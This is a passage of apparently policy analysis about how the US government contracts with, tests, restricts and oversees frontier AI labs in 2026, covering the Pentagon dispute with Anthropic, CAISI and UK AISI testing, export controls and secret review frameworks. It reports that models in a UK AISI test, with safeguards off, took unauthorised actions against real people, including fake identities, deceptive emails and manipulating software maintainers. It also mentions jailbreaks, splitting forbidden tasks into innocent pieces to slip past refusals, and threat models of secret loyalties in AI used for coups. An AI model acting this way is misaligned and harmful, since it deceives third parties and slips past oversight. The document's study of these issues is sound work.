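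Even less is public about Google's and xAI's contracts. Both companies agreed to put their tools on classified networks, but by September the government had not released those contracts to The Intercept. The documents it did release for the two companies contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. Toh and Mullins (2026) conclude in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals with Anthropic's rivals appear to give the military more control over how it uses their models. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic, as DW reported.

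### Who can check a limit on a classified network?

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon kept to Anthropic's limits. After the company hands over a model for a classified system, it cannot see the prompts, or alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The California court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

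A lab that asks how a customer used its technology can have the question held against it, so other labs might reasonably decide it is safer not to ask. After the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor involved, about its technology's role. Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

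OpenAI's engineers will be closer to the people using its models and might notice misuse. But their job is to help those people use the system, and secrecy rules would probably stop them from reporting a breach to anyone outside the government.

The Pentagon therefore mostly has to check itself. It can see how its staff use a model, which the lab cannot, but it has put little effort into this oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's working council on responsible AI held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. By February 2026 the department had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, according to Bot Mutiny. Toh and Mullins add that the military has limited capacity to oversee models it mostly rents. It may not understand those models as well as the labs do. Congressional committees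 and inspectors general can look into secret programmes, but they would first need a reason to suspect a breach.

A lab can't verify that the military is obeying a limit written only into a contract. It could train its model to refuse mass surveillance, so that the limit worked without an inspector, but a user could still get around it by dividing a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Training the limit into the model may also give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the lab, because the majority in the D.C. Circuit's ruling treated Anthropic's power to shape how Claude behaves as the source of the risk.

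### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument, as Michael put it, is that the military's rules and policies could not be left "in the hands of one private company". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not Amodei. If several suppliers set different rules, commanders would have to follow a different policy for each one.

There is also the practical argument that somebody has to decide what a phrase such as "mass surveillance" covers in borderline cases. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions only if officials called the company in real time to ask. The D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every possible use of Claude by every contractor would bring delay and expense, and that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that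 this kind of uncertainty is an operational burden when the military relies on a supplier for critical work.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He based Anthropic's limits on what the company knew about how its models behave and fail. A manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose is usually free not to sell it for that purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

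The two sides' principles conflict less than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. If both sides had acted on these principles, the dispute would have ended with a cancelled contract. Something similar happened in 2018. After thousands of its employees protested, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a programme that used AI to find military targets, and Palantir soon took over the work.

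Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement but used a rarely invoked security law instead. Using that law is much harder to defend than the principle that officials should set military policy. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went further, because using it would have taken away the right to decline altogether.

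### Does dependence on government silence labs?

Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab with large government contracts can still say no. But its expected public-sector business was only about 1% of its likely 2026 revenue, so the case is a poor test of how a lab that relied heavily on the state would behave.

Competition probably mattered more than revenue in the other labs' decisions to sign. Google earns nearly all its money elsewhere and still accepted a classified deal. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so a lab that refused could expect to lose the work without preventing the use it objected to. Some executives may have agreed with the Pentagon, so the signings don't show which of them felt unable to refuse.

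The government also depended on Anthropic. Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks, and in October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. In April, while the government was defending the label in court, White House officials were discussing working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A lab whose model was easier to replace would have had less protection.

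Anthropic continued to speak publicly. In April the D.C. Circuit found that the company had not shown any chilling of its speech during the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. It kept campaigning for AI regulation even after a separate government order led it to disable two models in June. The effect on others may be larger. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions discouraged professional debate about AI's risks. Both groups were supporting Anthropic, so some people were still willing to speak, though through associations or as individuals. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief "in their personal capacities", and Clearinghouse lists no brief from either company. That could reflect fear of the government or simply reluctance to help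 a competitor.

### Limits on use and the safety of the model

Anthropic's two limits concern what the military does with Claude, while safety oversight concerns the model itself. The Pentagon could respect both limits and still run a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities, or it could use a thoroughly tested model to monitor millions of Americans.

Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare concerns both lab independence and safety oversight. An independent tester could have examined the claim by measuring how often the model made mistakes in realistic conditions, but the dispute centered on contract wording and whether officials trusted the company.

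Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before the department uses it, and the California court found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. The testers are therefore more independent of the lab than a company's own evaluators are. But the Pentagon is also the customer, and it tests whether the model suits its missions, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe for everyone else.

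Michael's memo raised general safety concerns, such as hidden biases and models that change over time. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so if these concerns were serious enough to exclude Anthropic, they were also a reason to examine OpenAI's and Google's models more closely. But the government applied the label only to Anthropic, which had refused its terms.

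Contracts have become one of the main ways the United States sets rules for military AI. They are quick to write, and a large buyer can insist on access and information that no statute requires. But the public can't read most of the terms, and the two parties can change them without telling anyone. Americans the military might watch have no say in the negotiations and probably couldn't enforce a surveillance clause in court. A law setting the same limit would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it used, and no company would lose a contract by insisting on that limit.

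## How do governments test models before release, and can they stop one?

American and British officials test frontier models before release only when the developers agree to it, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model that does badly. Other parts of the US government have stepped in to restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI restricted one of its models at the request of two White House offices. No AI safety law sets out when officials may intervene in these ways, and the rules they presented to the labs in August are secret.

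### What happens under a testing agreement

CAISI made its first testing agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release but made no provision for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated the first two to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

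A test starts when a lab gives CAISI access to a model, usually one the public can't use yet. Labs frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about whether it could. Removing the refusals lets them measure what a criminal could do with the model after stealing it or getting around its safeguards. Testers can also leave the safeguards on and try to break them.

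Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's staff in testing models, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which some work on weapons requires. The testing focuses mainly on threats to national security rather than harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice. It is also meant to show the government how American AI compares with that of foreign competitors, including China.

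CAISI shares its findings with the lab, which can then make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Labs also help with the testing. While CAISI was examining GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This help probably saves the testers a lot of time, but it also means the developer is present when they interpret awkward results.

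If the result is bad, the lab can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Yet Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request to OpenAI in June was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. So none of those evaluations is known to have led officials to ask for a delay, although some may have led labs to make changes in private.

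UK AISI also tests by agreement. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes its role as voluntary but more institutionalised than that of testers under the American framework. By mid-2026, CAISI had stopped publishing test results, but UK AISI was still doing so.

### What two tests found

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through unusually heavy testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that in the weeks before the model's release on 9 June, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Anthropic warned at launch that narrower ones probably existed.

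Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI has stopped publishing, the public has to rely on Anthropic for CAISI's verdict on Anthropic's own product.

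In July, UK AISI tested how well Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them internet access and turned off important safety classifiers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The incident had little to do with the safeguards on models on sale.

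The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate failures. UK AISI's researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. UK AISI is fixing its laboratory by adding network controls and real-time monitoring. Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous, so a government that wants to test powerful models needs secure facilities as well as good examiners.

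### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary scheme described earlier, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for reviewing the models that do best on it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to lead national security work on AI.

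The order applies to any "covered frontier model" but doesn't define one. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified threshold based on "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was only average at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore seem to fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

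Under the framework that the White House ordered, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered;
- give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

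The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a lab planned to give a model to its partners on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August. Officials would then be the only outsiders with the model for up to a month.

The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A White House official later cited this clause as proof that companies need no permission, but it limits only what that section authorises. The order's general provisions leave every department's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

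Developers also face some pressure to participate. The order sets no penalty for staying out, but Levi and colleagues advised developers that doing so might make it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service warned that the testing could still leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

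### How 90 days became 30

The draft order set a window three times as long. It asked labs to give officials access to a new model 90 days or more ahead of its launch, Axios reported on 20 May in *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order the next day in front of technology executives. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington.

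Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between the Wednesday evening and the Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump gave reporters much the same reason, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed the version with the 30-day window less than two weeks later.

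It is hard to say how much the calls changed. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI supported the draft, according to Semafor. There were also practical objections to the longer window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, and CAISI might not have had the staff to review them all. But days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's supporters had urged him to make testing mandatory.

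Even so, this episode comes closer to regulatory capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, than CAISI's change of name does. Executives with a direct interest in the rule intervened, and the final rule required less of their companies. But their definition requires a consistent or repeated shift, and this happened only once. A shorter review could also serve the public if delay really put the country at risk.

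Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation would backfire on those who wanted government kept out of AI. Without settled rules, they argued, officials would still get involved, but through back channels and on terms they made up for each case. Trump did eventually sign an order, but the framework it called for was not due until August, and the following weeks went much as Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared.

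### The June directive

The government stepped in three times that summer, with a different method each time.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Labs' early-access programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
| When | 12–30 June | 25 June–9 July | Reported 17 July |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices | New "Gold Eagle" programme |
| Legal basis | Export controls | A request | Voluntary, according to the White House |
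| Effect | Nobody could use either model | About 20 approved companies at first | Government approves the partners |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent its order to Anthropic late on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, which is known as a "deemed export". Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order's terms also excluded the British testers who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards.

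The government's legal basis for the order was a law for controlling exports, not one for judging whether a model is safe to sell. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the order to concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to a disagreement about the jailbreak. The letter gave Anthropic no details. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

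Officials had moved quickly. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about his researchers' findings that same Friday, and that the president agreed they posed a risk. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no lab could release a new model.

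Many cybersecurity experts who saw Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic that the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. But there is a reasonable case for what officials did. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards. Someone credible had just reported a hole in those safeguards. Stopping sales of a medicine or car while experts look into such a report is common, though it is much less common to do so without telling the manufacturer what the problem is.

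The quarrel over military contracts made it harder to judge the government's motive for the order. Sy and Hudgins's guest, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said many people were asking whether the order was about Anthropic or about all the most advanced American models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials really were worried about hacking and that their concern extended beyond Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after launching.

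The US government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Besides the new classifier, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department ended its licence requirement once Anthropic had made security commitments. Anthropic's promises could improve the tests, but it made them while trying to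 get its main product back on sale, and they mean that government testers will do some of their work on computers paid for by a company they are testing.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). AI researchers normally use that word to mean that a model does what its developers or users intend. Being safe is different from serving one country's interests, and the government has published nothing that shows which standard Anthropic had to meet.

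### Choosing who may use a model

On 25 June, after OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the release. OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. About 20 companies got access at first. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

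OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own assessment, the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks, and was below the "critical" level in the company's safety framework.

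After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that anyone would be able to use the model from 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official seems to be right about the law. But two weeks before the request, the government had made another lab withdraw its best models within hours. OpenAI almost certainly remembered this, and a request can work like an order when a company knows what might follow a refusal.

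In July the government reportedly began choosing customers as a matter of policy. Until then, Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, and OpenAI had chosen users for its own models through a programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration now decided who could join (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A central government body under the new Gold Eagle programme would choose which partners received new models, according to Quartz (2026). The White House again called participation voluntary. The account relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with what had already happened to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

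Sacks, who had left his White House post, warned in late June that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy for beating China. He had helped stop the draft order a month earlier because he feared licensing. The restrictions that followed were closer to licensing than anything in the draft, which was voluntary.

### The secret framework of August

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It presented the final text to a larger group of companies on 4 August but would not let them scan or photograph it. They have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still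 not released the framework.

The known details come from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. One source summed up the definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". Various officials carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. These precautions are sensible because a federal store of unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies.

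Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage covers something closer to what customers will get than testing an early version would. But by then the company has probably set a launch date, so any serious problem is expensive to fix. Its staff may also have been using the model for months, and the test comes too late to prevent harm from that use. Some of OpenAI's recent hacking incidents involved an unreleased model.

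One reported term, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, might narrow the gap. Nolan took this to mean the lab's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for a month, which few safety rules anywhere do. But the phrase could also refer to government employees. Until the White House publishes the text, outsiders can't tell whether it contains a major safety measure or a routine security rule.

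The voluntary American scheme exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary scheme would have little influence over their developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Smaller American developers of open models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

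People who usually disagree about regulation both criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". There is good reason to hide the exact threshold, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to stay just below it. But the June order classified only the test and the threshold, not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

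It is also unclear whether any allied government can be a trusted partner. In May, a technology industry source asked whether labs that shared a model with Washington could still give it to allies for their own tests. In late September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. Washington's new control over access may partly explain this, or the labs may have had their own reasons, but UK AISI had no power to require them to submit their models.

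### What a power to stop releases is worth

The events of June advanced safety in one respect. Federal officials can normally test a frontier model only if its developer consents, but this time they made a company withdraw a model it wanted to sell. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that a government willing to block models over hacking could also prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development. Labs may take CAISI's findings more seriously once they know the government can act on them. Anthropic protested, but still said the government should be able to block unsafe models.

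The government's power to stop a model has practical limits. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the order, long enough for an attacker to make some use of it. The government could stop it only because customers reached it through computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

Favouritism is the most immediate danger. An official who approves a list of 20 companies also decides which of their competitors must wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that companies left off the list may be less prepared for new cyberattacks. They thought the risk in the draft order was worth taking because the cyber threat was so serious, but that was before officials began approving individual customers. So far there is no public evidence that anyone bought a place or lost one for political reasons, though such evidence would be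 difficult to find because the criteria are secret.

Retaliation is a danger even if officials sometimes act in good faith, because a lab that has criticised the administration can't tell whether an order like the one in June reflects a technical finding or a grudge. A source told Axios that companies cooperate with the framework to stay in the government's "good graces". That is a bad reason to submit to a safety test, because it rewards companies for being friendly, and a friendly company can still have a dangerous model.

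Concentrated power is a longer-term worry. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that would obey. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others rely on. Or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The American arrangements are mainly relevant to the third, since officials can have a model for up to a month before other outsiders and then help decide who gets it next.

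That is far from a coup, because the officials come from several agencies and are supposed to test the model in a secure place that records who uses it. Davidson and his co-authors are as worried about the heads of AI companies as about heads of government, so letting labs privately choose who gets their best models would not solve the problem. They recommend sharing capabilities among several independent parties and strengthening oversight of AI projects. By that standard, the access logs are useful only if someone outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee, can read them.

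Most of these dangers come from how the government used its power, and a statute could reduce them without removing the power to stop a model. Anthropic asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order gave the company no specific reasons and cited no published standard. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure, at least by Anthropic's own tests, because weaker models could do the same things. A company shouldn't write the standard for recalling its own products, but a regulator could start from a scoring system like this.

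A law would also have to specify who holds the power. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants it in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The security agencies have more secret knowledge of the threats, but they could still give evidence to a civilian regulator. If that regulator had to publish its reasons, a lab could challenge them in court, and its competitors would know what to fix in their own models.

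## Who controls the government's testers and what they publish?

In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, was told to stop publishing its evaluations, and came under closer White House supervision. UK AISI has far more money and publishes more, but no statute protects its freedom to publish.

### Directors without protection

Congress has never written CAISI into law, so its director has no fixed term and little protection against political dismissal. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. She had overseen the original testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she joined Anthropic later that year.

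In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, based on unnamed sources, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his onboarding.

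A former Anthropic researcher who runs tests on Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of decisions about that company. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts suggests that officials objected to that. If the Post was right, he lost the job because of his link to a lab in dispute with the administration.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. In April a Commerce spokesman announced him as the "next Director". He resigned in July after three months, and an unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

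### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about half of one per cent of NIST's total of $1.85 billion, which members of the U.S. House (2026) cited in a letter supporting the agency's funding.

A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's annual total to about $15 million. Comparisons with Britain vary depending on whether they count the loan. ABC News put the center's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

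| Budget or proposal | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024–2026 | 10 million |
| CAISI's funding including the loan | About 15 million |
| House bill to write CAISI into law | 20 million |
| Minimal version of CAISI, as estimated by the think tank IFP | 26 million |
| Regular testing, including of Chinese models, as estimated in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* | 60 million |
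| UK AISI, implied by the comparisons above | 80–90 million |
| Eventual need, according to Representative Jay Obernolte | Close to 100 million |

The bill's $20 million is the most that House budget rules allowed. Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the bill, offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the larger sum.

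Underfunding can also weaken a tester's independence by making help from companies more attractive. Anthropic's June promise of computing power for government testing is worth much more to a center with $15 million than to one with $100 million.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

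Later descriptions of CAISI as having "stopped publishing its research" overstate the halt. CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 17 July. Six days later, it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It published a report on Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). It has also issued draft guidance on running evaluations.

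But NIST's list of the center's news includes no assessment of an American model since June. The latest pre-deployment test of an American model on the list was run jointly with UK AISI, before the center became CAISI in 2025. Even before the halt, the public saw results from only a few of the center's evaluations.

Officials also control what CAISI publishes about Chinese models. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders hesitated. When the department published a DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Lutnick used it to promote American companies, saying in NIST's announcement that the report "is clear that American AI dominates."

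Members of both parties have objected to the restrictions. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the block on reports, and the removal of documents about testing agreements. He also asked about findings missing from the reports that CAISI was still releasing. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results, but according to press reports Khanna cited, the latest evaluations no longer included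 such findings. Fear of helping hackers is unlikely to explain why they were left out.

### Does secrecy need to cover whole reports?

Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a full report on a model that is good at hacking might contain working attack code, prompts that get round the model's safeguards, or details of unfixed software flaws. Exact scores are less dangerous, though a thief could use them to work out which model is worth stealing.

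CAISI has shown that it can report roughly how dangerous a model is without explaining how to carry out an attack. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers ran Kimi K3 ten times against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. It reached step 17 on average and finished once. The best American models, which the text doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 tasks based on known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

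The misuse argument also doesn't explain why CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models but not American ones. Four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, the testers announced that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If test results help criminals choose a tool, publishing these results was riskier than publishing results for a closed American model, whose developer can block users and repair its safeguards.

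There may be innocent reasons for the difference. American labs share unreleased models under agreements that may include confidentiality terms, and the AI Action Plan called for published work on Chinese models. But a government that wants American AI to win also has more to gain from publicising the weaknesses of its rivals' models.

CAISI could publish its findings in stages. It could say immediately that it had tested a model, how long it had for testing, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the lab acted on the results. Scores could follow some months after release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) already compares that model's abilities with those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two American models that had been out for months. Details of a flaw could wait until the developer had fixed it, much as security researchers often give a company 90 days before describing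 a vulnerability publicly. Attack code and classified methods could stay secret.

Even the first stage would have been useful in June. CAISI could have published one sentence confirming or correcting Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5, without helping an attacker. Labs might be less candid with a tester that publishes more, but UK AISI published results on American models for years while the labs kept giving it access.

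### Moving closer to the White House

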